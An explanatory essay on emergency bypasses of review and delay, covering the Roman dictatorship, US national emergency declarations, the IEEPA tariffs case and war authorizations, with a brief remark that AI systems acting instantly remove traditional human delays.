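# Emergency powers and override clauses as routes around checks

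## What an emergency bypass is and how one is built

An emergency bypass is a rule or mechanism that lets someone skip a review or delay on the ground that a situation is urgent. The ordinary channel is the review, approval or waiting period that applies when nobody claims an emergency. Bypasses exist in hospital record systems, in the software behind some cryptocurrencies and, most visibly, in constitutions. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency*, about 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014.

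A delay with no exception does harm in a real emergency, when waiting is worse than making a mistake. But if the exception is easy to use, anyone in a hurry can avoid the delay by calling the matter urgent.

In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter he wrote in the 1510s, Machiavelli argued that the law should provide for emergencies in advance. No council or magistrate in a republic can do much alone, and getting several to agree takes time, so the usual remedies come too late when the danger is urgent. A republic whose laws allow no exception must then either keep to its rules and perish or break them to survive. Machiavelli thought breaking them was dangerous even when it works, because people who get used to breaking rules for good ends will later see others break them for bad ends under the same pretext.

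Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed in *The Dictatorship*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), that legal procedures take time that a crisis may not allow. But he worried less about the abuse of an emergency office than about its "cheapening". If officials use it for routine business, people come to regard it as an empty title, and it carries less weight when a real danger arrives.

An instruction to move money or dismiss staff used to pass through people, who needed hours or weeks to carry it out. That delay gave others time to object and the person in charge time to reconsider, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. An AI system that carries out instructions at once removes the delay, unless someone deliberately adds one back. Whoever does so will also have to decide what happens in an emergency.

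### The seven parts of a bypass

Every bypass, legal or technical, has seven parts, even if its designers settled some of them by saying nothing.

1. **Trigger:** the condition or declaration that opens the bypass.
2. **Declarer:** the person or body that decides whether the trigger is met. Where the person who wants to use the bypass can decide this alone, the trigger is self-certified.
3. **Scope:** what the bypass permits.
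4. **Duration:** how long it stays open. A date on which the power ends unless someone acts to renew it is a sunset.
5. **Review:** who examines the use of the bypass, and what they can do about it.
6. **Record:** what trace each use leaves.
7. **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the action afterwards.

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* uses a similar set of six questions: what conditions are necessary, who declares the emergency, who ends it, who monitors the legality of what the government does, who exercises the powers, and what those powers are. It omits record and reversibility. A constitutional lawyer can perhaps take the record for granted, since governments normally declare states of emergency in public, but a nurse who opens a drug cabinet early leaves no trace unless somebody has built a log.

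The chapter's figures also show that the grounds for declaring an emergency can widen while approval requirements become more common. Among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that named disasters as a ground rose from 6.9 percent in 1950 to 37.6 percent in 2017. Over the same period, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 to 81 percent, but the share that required another body to approve the declaration also rose, from 44 to 56 percent.

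### The Roman dictatorship as an example

The Roman Republic divided executive power among magistrates who served for one year, with two consuls at the top. In a crisis, the Romans could place a single dictator above them all. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC, served by roughly 70 men. Rome had no written constitution, so historians infer the rules of the office from what the dictators did. For the earliest dictators, historians depend on accounts written centuries later.

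Rome usually appointed a dictator in response to a military danger, though no statute defined what justified an appointment. Each dictator received a stated task, or *causa*. The most common was "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war. Other dictators took office to hold elections while the consuls were away, to perform a religious rite or to put down sedition. In 216 BC one took office to refill the Senate, because so many senators had died at the battle of Cannae.

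Declaring the emergency took more than one person. The Senate advised the consuls to appoint a dictator, and a consul then chose him. The advice was not binding, but Devereaux knows of only one occasion, in 431 BC, when the consuls resisted it. A consul could choose anyone except himself, so he could not declare an emergency and take the powers himself. The consuls lost rank when a dictator took office, and Machiavelli thought they would resent this less if they made the choice. Losing rank also gave them a reason to appoint dictators sparingly.

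The dictator could act without consulting anyone, but only within his task. He could not make laws by himself, the other magistrates kept their posts, and he had no control over the tribunes of the plebs, officials charged with protecting the common people. Manius Valerius, dictator in 494 BC, won the war he was appointed to fight and then urged the Senate to compromise with the plebeians. When it refused, he told the senators that his powers did not cover internal strife, and resigned.

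The length of a dictator's term is less certain than most textbooks suggest. Appian's *Civil Wars*, a history from the second century AD, limits it to six months, while Devereaux says dictators served for six months or until the task was done, whichever came first. The historian Mark Wilson doubts that the limit was ever a standing rule, according to a 2022 review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* of his book *Dictator* (2021). Some dictators stayed longer than six months, but by custom they resigned once the task was complete, and in 66 cases Wilson finds only one man who tried to stay on after that. Cincinnatus, the most famous of those who resigned, did so after 15 days in 458 BC. Dictators also had a reason to resign early, in Devereaux's view, because a short and successful term earned a politician more credit than a long one.

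The dictatorship of Lucius Manlius in 363 BC is an example of this review. The Romans appointed him to perform a religious ceremony, but he wanted to command in a war and began to conscript men. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* says that all the tribunes resisted him until he resigned. One of them impeached him the following year. Historians disagree about how far former dictators generally had to answer for their acts, so Manlius's case may not be typical.

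The Romans recorded each dictator in the *Fasti*, their official list of magistrates. They even listed Claudius Glicia, a freed slave whom a consul named dictator in 249 BC to spite the Senate, and who had to step down at once.

A dictator could not change the constitution, so there was little constitutional change to reverse, but an execution or a lost battle was permanent. Rousseau discusses a later episode, the conspiracy of Catiline in 63 BC, when the Senate appointed no dictator and instead charged the consuls with the safety of the republic. One of them, Cicero, illegally put citizens to death. His opponents later called him to account and he went into exile, but the executions could not be undone.

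On Devereaux's count, none of the roughly 85 dictatorships ended in a seizure of power. He explains that dictators commanded a citizen militia, and only for a few months, which was too short to win an army's loyalty against the state. Rousseau's worry has more support in the record. The last seven dictators before the office fell out of use, from 213 to 202 BC, all took on this emergency power to hold elections and spare a consul the journey home.

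The Romans then appointed no dictator for about 120 years. When Sulla marched his army into Rome in 82 BC, both consuls were dead or in flight. He told the Senate to choose an *interrex*, a temporary official whose only job was to hold elections for new consuls. Appian recounts that Sulla then wrote to this official proposing a dictator with no fixed term, and added that he could serve in that role himself. Caesar obtained the title by a similar route 33 years later, and by then almost every part of the old design had changed.

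| Part | Sulla, 82–79 BC | Caesar, 49–44 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Reforming the constitution", a task no earlier dictator had held | Civil war at first, later Sulla's open-ended task |
| Declarer | In effect Sulla, through a law that an assembly passed under threat from his army | A praetor, Lepidus, who proposed a law in Caesar's favor |
| Scope | Making laws by decree, choosing and expelling senators | Making laws by decree |
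| Duration | No limit, though he resigned | Repeated renewals, then perpetual from early 44 BC |
| Review | The tribunes lost their power over him | He threatened the tribunes with violence |
| Record | The old title, for what was in effect a new office | The same old title |
| Reversibility | Former allies soon repealed key reforms; the killings were final | Antony abolished the office after Caesar's murder; the republic did not recover |

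The unlimited term is the best-known of these changes, but Sulla could set it and the other terms as he liked only because he could first arrange his own appointment. Neither Machiavelli nor Devereaux blames the office itself. Long military commands had given generals armies that would follow them against the state, and Machiavelli remarks that men with such forces would have found another title if that of dictator had not existed. The Roman case suggests that the written terms of a bypass hold only while someone outside it is strong enough to enforce them.

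### Halting and expediting, declared and standing

The dictatorship was an expediting power, meaning that it let an action go ahead sooner or without review. A halting power stops, pauses or freezes an action. The tribunes had one, and in the Manlius affair they used it to stop the dictator, who was raising an army. A mistaken halt is usually easier to undo. If someone halts a bank transfer by mistake, the customer usually loses a day and gets the transfer in the end, but if someone releases a fraudulent transfer early, the money may be gone. Halting can also do lasting damage when it stops a medicine or a rescue, but a designer can generally make halting easy and expediting hard. A minister who "suspends" an environmental rule is using an expediting power, despite the word, because the building project that the rule was holding up may now go ahead.

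Emergency powers also differ in how they take effect. Some take effect only when someone declares an emergency, and then cover everything within their scope until the emergency ends. Others are always available, and the holder uses them for one action at a time, as when a nurse takes a drug before the pharmacist has checked the order. Opponents can see and challenge a declaration, but a single one may cover thousands of acts over many years. Powers that are always available need no declaration, so outsiders will learn how often people use them only if someone keeps and publishes records.

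An emergency bypass created for one crisis can become permanent. Machiavelli praised Venice for letting a few citizens decide urgent matters without further consultation. His modern translators think he meant the Council of Ten, which the Venetians created in 1310 as an extraordinary measure against a revolt and made a regular institution in 1355.

Designers must also choose when the check happens. Requiring someone else's approval beforehand guards best against irreversible harm, but it takes time, and the approver may be asleep or out of reach. Review afterward causes no delay during the crisis, but how much it restrains anyone depends on what the reviewer can still do. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* contrasts two traditions. Under the French state of siege, the legislature watches the government during the emergency, whereas under British martial law, the ordinary courts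 examine its conduct afterward. Many scholars have thought judges should wait because speed matters most in a crisis, but the chapter also cites critics who find the courts' record of restraining governments in emergencies dismal.

Some arrangements fall in between, letting the government act at once but requiring consent to continue. In one survey, the share of constitutions that set a fixed period for an emergency and left any extension to the legislature rose from a little under 19 percent in 1979 to 35.9 percent by 2017. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed raising the majority required for each successive extension, so that an ever smaller minority can end the emergency.

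### The bypass rate

The bypass rate is the share of eligible actions that go through the bypass. An action is eligible if the ordinary channel would otherwise have covered it.

Suppose a company holds every large payment for 48 hours but lets managers release urgent ones immediately. In the first year it makes 1,000 large payments and managers release 20 of them early, a bypass rate of 2 percent. The average payment waits about 47 hours. In the fifth year managers release 400 out of 1,000, so the bypass rate is 40 percent and the average wait is about 29 hours, although nobody has changed the rule.

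The number of bypasses means little without the total number of payments. Another company that released 20 payments early, but made only 25, has a bypass rate of 80 percent. Even a low rate can hide a failure, because people choose which actions to send through the bypass. If a dishonest manager pushes through one fraudulent payment a year, the rate may be only a tenth of one percent, but the delay has failed to stop the payment it was meant to stop. Calculating the rate by value or by type of action, as well as by number, therefore helps.

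For a declared power, the nearest equivalent is the share of time the emergency is in force. If all of Rome's 85 or so dictators had served a full six months, the city would have been under a dictator for about 42 of the 300 years from 501 to 202 BC, or 14 percent of the time. A few served longer, but many resigned much earlier, so the true figure was probably lower.

A bypass may be used at a high rate because its trigger is so loose that people claim emergencies that do not exist, or because the delay covers many actions that never needed one, so sensible people go around it. The first problem calls for a stricter bypass and the second for a narrower delay. Someone has to read the records of individual uses to tell which problem it is.

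## National emergency declarations in the United States

Under American law, the president decides whether a national emergency exists and then uses the powers that this decision makes available. Rome separated these roles by letting a consul name a dictator but not name himself.

A president ordinarily needs a statute passed by both houses of Congress to gain a new power, and an emergency declaration bypasses that step. The US Constitution has no separate set of rules for emergencies, and it gives the few crisis powers it mentions to Congress, such as the power to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention. Congress has passed standby laws that a president can activate in a crisis. In Senate testimony titled *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) compares these laws to an advance medical directive, because Congress has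 to guess what a president might need when there is no time to vote. Goitein runs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without a law authorizing it, to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Emergency powers give leaders a reason to find a crisis, and Justice Robert Jackson, in a separate opinion quoted in Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security*, suspected that the framers had left such powers out of the Constitution because they "would tend to kindle emergencies."

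### How the National Emergencies Act works

Presidents since Woodrow Wilson have activated standby laws by declaring national emergencies, but for decades no statute governed how they did so or when an emergency ended. In the early 1970s Senator Charles Mathias discovered that Truman's 1950 declaration, made at the start of the Korean War, was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A special Senate committee found in 1973 that four emergencies were still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the 1933 banking crisis, Truman had declared the one Mathias discovered, and Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971.

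Together they gave the president access to hundreds of powers, including the power to seize property, control transport and communications, and institute martial law. The committee observed that most Americans had spent their entire lives under emergency rule.

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set a procedure for using emergency powers that other laws grant. The president signs a declaration, names the powers he intends to use, and publishes the declaration in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The emergency ends after one year unless he publishes a notice continuing it. Every six months, he must report to Congress on what the emergency has cost, and Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending it.

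The Act does not define an emergency. An early draft allowed a declaration only when the president found it "essential" to the defense, safety or well-being of the country. A Senate committee removed this wording because it thought it was too broad and feared that a president would read it as a new grant of power. The committee left the definition to the individual statutes that confer emergency powers. Goitein points out that most of those statutes contain no definition either and require only that the president has declared an emergency. The committee had tried to narrow the conditions for a declaration, but its change left almost none.

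A declaration gives the president access to more than 130 statutory powers, most of which are available even if they are unrelated to the emergency. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18* cites, among others, a power to take over or shut down radio communications and another to suspend the ban on testing chemical and biological agents on people without their knowledge. By the Brennan Center's count in 2024, presidents had never used nearly 70 percent of these powers.

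### How Congress lost its veto

The main check in the 1976 Act was the concurrent resolution, which let Congress end an emergency at any time by a simple majority in each house, without the president's approval.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights by a resolution that is not sent to the president to sign or veto. Congress then amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which goes to the president like a bill. A president who has just declared an emergency will normally veto a resolution to end it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

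If every member votes, ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives, up from 218, and 67 in the Senate, up from 51. A president who keeps the support of 34 senators can therefore maintain an emergency even if everyone else in Congress opposes it.

Congress showed little interest in using its power to review and end national emergencies. Goitein estimates that it should have met more than 90 times by 2024 to review them. Before 2019, members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency, and the president revoked that declaration before they could vote.

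The first real test came in February 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border so that he could move money from military construction to a border wall. Both houses passed a resolution to end it, and he vetoed the resolution on March 15. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, short of the 286 votes it needed, according to reform proposals from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress passed a second resolution in September, which Trump also vetoed, and the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override, seven votes short. Under the Act as Congress first wrote it, the emergency would have ended in March 2019. Instead, it lasted until President Biden terminated it on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it when he returned to office in January 2025, also on his first day.

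Congress has ended one national emergency by joint resolution, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. President Biden signed the resolution, but he had already promised to end the emergency that May.

### How many emergencies are in force

The best public record is the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list of every declaration since the Act took effect. In June 2026 it had 91 entries. Published totals of those still active disagree, and the entries explain why:

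| Status in June 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Declared or renewed within the previous 12 months | 47 |
| Revoked, terminated or expired | 34 |
| Never terminated and never renewed, so lapsed under the one-year rule | 4 |
| Declared in 2024 or early 2025, with neither a renewal nor a termination listed | 6 |

The number of active emergencies is therefore between 47 and 53. The Brennan Center put it at 51 in an October 2026 report, which the law professor Ilya Somin quotes (Somin (2026), in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*).

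President Carter declared the oldest active emergency on November 14, 1979, in response to the hostage crisis in Iran. At least one emergency has been in force 100 percent of the time in the 47 years since, compared with at most about 14 percent for the Roman dictatorship. The comparison is rough, because a dictator held much wider power than a president uses to freeze the assets of a few foreign officials. But a legislature that sees an emergency in force every day has little reason to treat the next one as unusual.

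The one-year limit has done little to end old emergencies, because the president, who would lose the powers, decides whether to renew them. To renew an emergency, the president only has to issue a short notice, and presidents often issue several at once. On March 24, 2026, Trump renewed four emergencies, concerning South Sudan, Russia, cyberattacks and the trade deficit. In 2018 the government issued its notice renewing a 1995 emergency over Iran two months late. The emergency had technically lapsed, but the Brennan Center still lists it as continuous, with a further renewal in March 2026.

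Presidents can also use old declarations for new purposes. President George W. Bush declared an emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he and his successors renewed it every year through August 2025, the latest renewal on the June list. Bush used it to call up reservists and extend soldiers' service for the war in Iraq. In 2017 Trump used it to deal with a shortage of Air Force pilots. Because the declaration was still in force, neither president had to justify declaring a new emergency or asking Congress for a law.

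### Sanctions as the routine use

Most declarations have the narrower purpose of imposing economic sanctions on foreigners. Of the 79 emergencies that Goitein counted in 2024, presidents had declared 72 wholly or mainly for that purpose. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president freeze assets and block transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Congress passed it to limit presidents' use of an older wartime law to regulate the American economy in peacetime.

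Officials have been open about how little the word "emergency" means in these declarations. In 2015 President Obama imposed sanctions on a group of Venezuelans and declared, as IEEPA requires, that the situation in Venezuela was an extraordinary threat to the United States. When Venezuela's president protested, Obama's deputy national security adviser, Ben Rhodes, replied that the government did not believe Venezuela posed such a threat and just had "a framework for how we formalize these executive orders." Rousseau feared this kind of "cheapening" of the dictatorship.

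Congress has had a part in this use of emergency powers. Six of the 91 declarations are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Presidents began issuing them in 1983 to keep export controls in force when the ordinary law lapsed, and the sixth, from August 2001, was still in force in June 2026. Goitein finds some evidence that when Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), it expected the act to fill such gaps.

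Presidents used emergency powers more sparingly for purposes other than sanctions. They declared emergencies after hurricanes, the 2001 attacks, two pandemics and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they usually ended them or let them lapse once the danger had passed. Goitein counted the 2019 border wall emergency as the only non-sanctions declaration that no sudden event had triggered. She also objected to Biden's use of the COVID-19 emergency to cancel student debt, a plan worth more than $400 billion that the Supreme Court struck down.

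Such restraint is now rarer. From 1979 to January 20, 2025, presidents declared 80 emergencies over 12 presidential terms, or about seven a term. Trump declared 11 in the first 17 months of his second term, including one over energy supply. Eight of those came by April 2, 2025, so the early pace is a poor guide to the whole term.

*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) instead counts executive orders and proclamations that mention an emergency and do not depend on IEEPA. Trump issued roughly as many of these in one year as any president since 2000 had issued in a whole presidency. The rate was close to that at the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic, though there was no comparable crisis. One emergency can produce several such orders, so the count is a better measure of how often the White House used emergency language in governing than of how many separate emergencies it claimed. Even so,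 it suggests that domestic policy has begun to follow the path that sanctions took decades ago.

### The 2025 tariffs and *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs. Congress has passed several laws that let the executive branch impose them, but these laws mention tariffs and set conditions, such as a finding that a foreign country's trade practices are unfair. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose any before 2025.

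On February 1, 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. On April 2 he declared another, over what he called "large and persistent" trade deficits, and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner. In July he declared an emergency concerning Brazil. Tariffs normally require months of investigation or a vote in Congress. Trump announced these on the same day as the emergencies, though some took effect later.

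Several parties sued. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs during 2025 but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so the government kept collecting the tariffs. Tariff revenue peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025, according to *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (Wiseman, 2026).

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The government relied on a phrase that lets the president "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating does not ordinarily include taxing, and that the government could not point to any other federal statute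 in which it did. None of the eight other verbs listed with "regulate", such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", lets a president raise revenue. The provision also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

The government also argued that a power to ban imports must include the milder power to tax them. The majority replied that a tariff differs in kind from the other powers because it raises money. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent that two other justices joined, thought a tariff was an ordinary way of controlling imports. He noted that a federal appeals court had upheld some tariffs under nearly identical wording in 1975, two years before Congress passed IEEPA.

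The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine, the principle that an executive action of great economic or political importance needs clear permission from Congress. Roberts and two others would also have relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough.

The Court decided the case on the scope of the powers IEEPA grants, so it left open whether a trade deficit that has lasted for decades can be the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that the law requires. Trump ended the tariffs on the day of the ruling but kept the emergency, and a month later he renewed it for another year. The declaration still gives him IEEPA's other powers, including the power to prohibit imports.

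Diamond reports that judges often treat the existence of a national emergency as a political question, meaning one for elected officials to settle. Nearly 100 of the powers that a declaration makes available have no other precondition, so a judge who accepts the declaration may have no legal standard left to apply. Diamond wants courts to look more closely when a government's stated reasons appear to be a pretext, and judges have sometimes done so. One judge blocked Trump from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon after finding that his reasons were "untethered to facts."

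The tariff case also shows that checking a bypass afterward may not undo all the harm. The Court could reverse the tariffs, and the government had to refund the importers who had paid them, but the drug tariffs had been in force for almost a year by then. Refunds to importers do not automatically reach customers who paid higher prices, or restore orders that a foreign supplier lost.

### Section 122 and the 150-day limit

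After the ruling, Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on imports worldwide under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs to deal with balance-of-payments problems. Unlike a national emergency, a Section 122 tariff ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it. The tariffs took effect four days after the Court's decision and were due to end on July 24, 2026.

Few people expected Congress to extend the tariffs, because voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the midterm elections were less than four months away. The tariffs would end if Congress did nothing, whereas an emergency under the National Emergencies Act can continue without action by Congress.

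The administration turned instead to Section 301 of the same law, which permits tariffs against countries whose trade practices are unreasonable or discriminatory. Officials had already been investigating 60 countries under that section. On July 23, one day before the deadline, Trump announced new tariffs on all 60 over their forced labor laws (Datoc, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*, 2026). Most major trading partners continued to face a tariff of at least 10 percent (Bloomberg, *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers*, 2026).

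The tariffs' 150-day limit took effect, but the policy continued under Section 301. This was still a gain for ordinary procedure, because Section 301 required officials to investigate and make findings about foreign trade practices, whereas IEEPA had required only a declaration. Importers would have noticed little difference. The 150 days gave the administration time to prepare the replacement, which Wiseman describes as the more durable of the two powers.

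In Bridges's *Trump's global tariffs set to expire soon*, industry insiders also say the administration could more simply have imposed the tariffs again under Section 122 itself. A time limit does little to constrain a president if a new declaration restarts it. A sunset on national emergencies would have the same gap unless Congress also barred a president from declaring the same emergency twice.

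### Proposals to reverse the default

Nearly every current reform proposal would make a national emergency work more like Section 122. The president could still act at once, but the emergency would end within days or weeks unless Congress voted to continue it. *Reality Check*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, describes this as replacing a power that only legislation can revoke with one that only legislation can extend. The president could no longer prolong an emergency with a veto.

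The proposals differ mainly in how long they give Congress to act. Senator Mike Lee introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act during Trump's first term and reintroduced it in 2023 with Democratic support. The Cato Institute's *Emergency Exit Strategy* compares an early version with a stricter bill from Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden. In November 2026, Somin and another law professor, Joshua Braver, suggested a limit that depends on whether Congress is in session, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

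| Proposal | Emergency ends unless Congress approves it within | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | No approval needed | One year, renewable by the president alone |
| Paul and Wyden | 72 hours | 90 days |
| Somin and Braver | 10 to 14 days | As long as the new law provides |
| Cato Institute | 20 days or a similar period | One year |
| Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | One year |
| Brennan Center | 30 days | One year |

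A shorter limit gives a president less time to do things that Congress cannot undo. But 72 hours is very little time for members to learn what has happened, and in a real disaster some may be unable to reach Washington.

In the abstract of their chapter, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), Braver and Somin argue that a deadline is not enough and that courts should also stop deferring to the president. They may have some support on the Supreme Court. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted against the tariffs, complained in a recent speech of a situation in which "everything is an emergency", as Somin (2026) reports in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*.

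### The case for flexibility on sanctions

Sanctions are the hardest case for these reforms. An order to freeze a foreign official's bank account works only if it takes effect before the official moves the money, so a president cannot ask Congress first. If Congress had to approve the freeze afterward and failed to vote in time, the freeze would end even if no member wanted it to. A foreign government under sanctions could wait for the deadline and hope for a deadlock. With about 50 emergencies in force, separate yearly approvals would also require roughly one vote a week in each house, and Congress has almost never held the reviews it had already committed to.

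Most reformers accept some of this argument. Paul and Wyden's bill would leave IEEPA alone, according to Reason's *Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden Pitch New Limitations on Presidential Emergency*. The Cato Institute would allow 90 days for IEEPA emergencies instead of 20, and Somin and Braver would allow 30 or 60. Goitein would let Congress approve sanctions programs as a package. She also doubts that a vote would solve the main problems with sanctions, and she wants fairer procedures for Americans caught up in them and wider exceptions for humanitarian aid.

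An exemption for IEEPA would let the president keep acting quickly, but it would leave most declarations outside the reform and would have excluded the 2025 tariffs, which Trump imposed under IEEPA. A longer deadline with a package vote seems the better compromise, since the president could still freeze assets within hours and Congress would have months to decide whether to keep them frozen. A declaration could still lapse by accident. The seriousness of that risk depends on whether Congress would start voting if declarations ended without its approval. The past four decades are poor evidence either way, because declarations continued when Congress did nothing.

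Reform has support in both parties. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* objects to Biden's use of emergency powers much as the Brennan Center objects to Trump's, and committees in both houses approved versions of the 30-day rule by large majorities in 2024. But a president can veto a bill that limits his own emergency powers. Diamond expects Trump to veto any such bill, and Congress would again need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

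## War authorizations that outlast their wars

On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress passed an authorization for war. It has no end date and, unlike the national emergency that President Bush declared the same day, needs no yearly renewal, so it stays in force until Congress repeals it.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so the ordinary way to start a new war is a vote in both houses. Presidents avoid that vote mainly by claiming that an old authorization covers the new enemy or by ordering an attack on their own authority as commander in chief. In 1973 Congress put a time limit on wars it has not authorized, but the limit does not apply once an authorization exists.

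### The 2001 authorization

The single operative sentence of the Authorization for Use of Military Force lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those who did. The purpose is to prevent further terrorism by the same parties. The sentence names no country or group, and the words "he determines" come close to letting the president decide for himself whether the condition for using force has been met.

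Al-Qaeda had carried out the September 11 attacks and the Taliban had sheltered it, so the 2001 authorization clearly covered the war in Afghanistan. Government lawyers applied it to later enemies by calling them "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the authorization. The Obama administration defined an associated force as an organized, armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners. The idea comes from the law of war, which lets a country fight those who join its enemy. Congress used the phrase in a 2011 law on detaining prisoners.

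This reading covered al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and al-Shabaab in Somalia, although neither group had formed by 2001. The Islamic State was harder to include because, although it grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, al-Qaeda disowned it in early 2014 and the two groups fought each other in Syria. The Obama administration argued that a group already covered by the authorization remained covered even if it fell out with al-Qaeda's leaders.

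In 2016 the Congressional Research Service found that Bush and Obama had cited the authorization 37 times, for actions in 14 countries and on the high seas. Some of these actions were only small deployments or training missions.

The wording still excludes some enemies. During Trump's first term, officials suggested that the authorization might cover Iran, because Iran had dealt with some al-Qaeda members before and after the attacks. Anderson (2026), a former State Department lawyer, reports in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that few people found this argument persuasive, and the administration did not rely on it when it killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

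### The Iraq authorizations of 1991 and 2002

For the Soleimani strike, the administration cited the October 2002 law that authorized force against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq." Congress had also authorized force against Iraq in January 1991, to drive its army out of Kuwait. Both laws named a country, unlike the 2001 authorization, but neither had an end date. The fighting over Kuwait ended about six weeks after the 1991 vote, and Saddam Hussein's government fell about six months after the 2002 vote.

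Later administrations put the 2002 law to new uses. Obama's lawyers cited it in 2014 as a further basis for fighting the Islamic State. Trump's lawyers cited it in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general, arguing that he was in Baghdad and threatened American forces in Iraq.

Congress repealed both Iraq authorizations in December 2025, as part of the annual defense act. The first had been law for almost 35 years and the second for 23. Repeal took little power from the president, because he could still cite the 2001 authorization or his own constitutional powers. Ten weeks later, Trump began a much larger war against Iran without asking Congress.

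### The Alien Enemies Act

Congress passed the Alien Enemies Act in 1798, when it expected a war with France. The act lets a president bypass the usual immigration procedures to detain and deport citizens of a hostile country who are in the United States. It applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" and the president proclaims it.

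Before 2025, presidents had used the Alien Enemies Act only during the War of 1812 and the two world wars. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let President Truman's government use it to deport a German three years after Germany surrendered. Five of the nine justices held that a war continues, for legal purposes, until the president and Congress end it.

In March 2025 Trump used the act without a war, proclaiming that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States in league with Venezuela's government. Officials put more than 100 Venezuelans on planes to a prison in El Salvador while a federal judge was holding an emergency hearing about them. The men had no chance to contest their removal, according to an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represent them (Ansari and Meraji, 2026, *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable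 for Defying a Court Order?*). The judge ordered the government to bring the planes back, but the men went to the prison, where most stayed for four months. At the end of September 2026 the courts had not decided whether officials should face criminal contempt charges.

On April 7, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled on procedure, voting five to four to let deportations under the act resume but requiring the government to give people notice and time to go to court. Later that month it issued a midnight order to stop a further group of removals. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes* (2025) recounts that officials were already loading detainees onto buses to the airport. In May the Court extended that order.

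Lower courts have had trouble reaching the question of whether a gang's crimes can amount to an invasion. In the leading case, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 against the government in September 2025. The full court set that ruling aside to rehear the case, but dismissed it in August 2026 because the government had deported the three plaintiffs under other laws, as Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* reports. The dismissal left the lawfulness of Trump's proclamation undecided. In November the Justice Department also dropped its appeal against a California order requiring notice before removal. *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* (Laila, 2026) quotes the department's motion. By dropping the appeal, the government accepted its loss in California but may have avoided a ruling that would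 bind a whole region.

### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973, after he had bombed Cambodia without congressional approval. The law sets out three steps for a president who sends forces into combat without authorization.

1. **Report:** within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, the president must report to Congress.
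2. **Sixty-day clock:** the president must stop using the forces within 60 days unless Congress has authorized the operation. The clock starts when he submits the report or when it is due, whichever comes first.
3. **Thirty-day withdrawal:** he can have up to 30 more days if he certifies that the safety of the troops requires it while he brings them out.

A president who takes the full 48 hours to report therefore has 62 days, or 92 with the extension.

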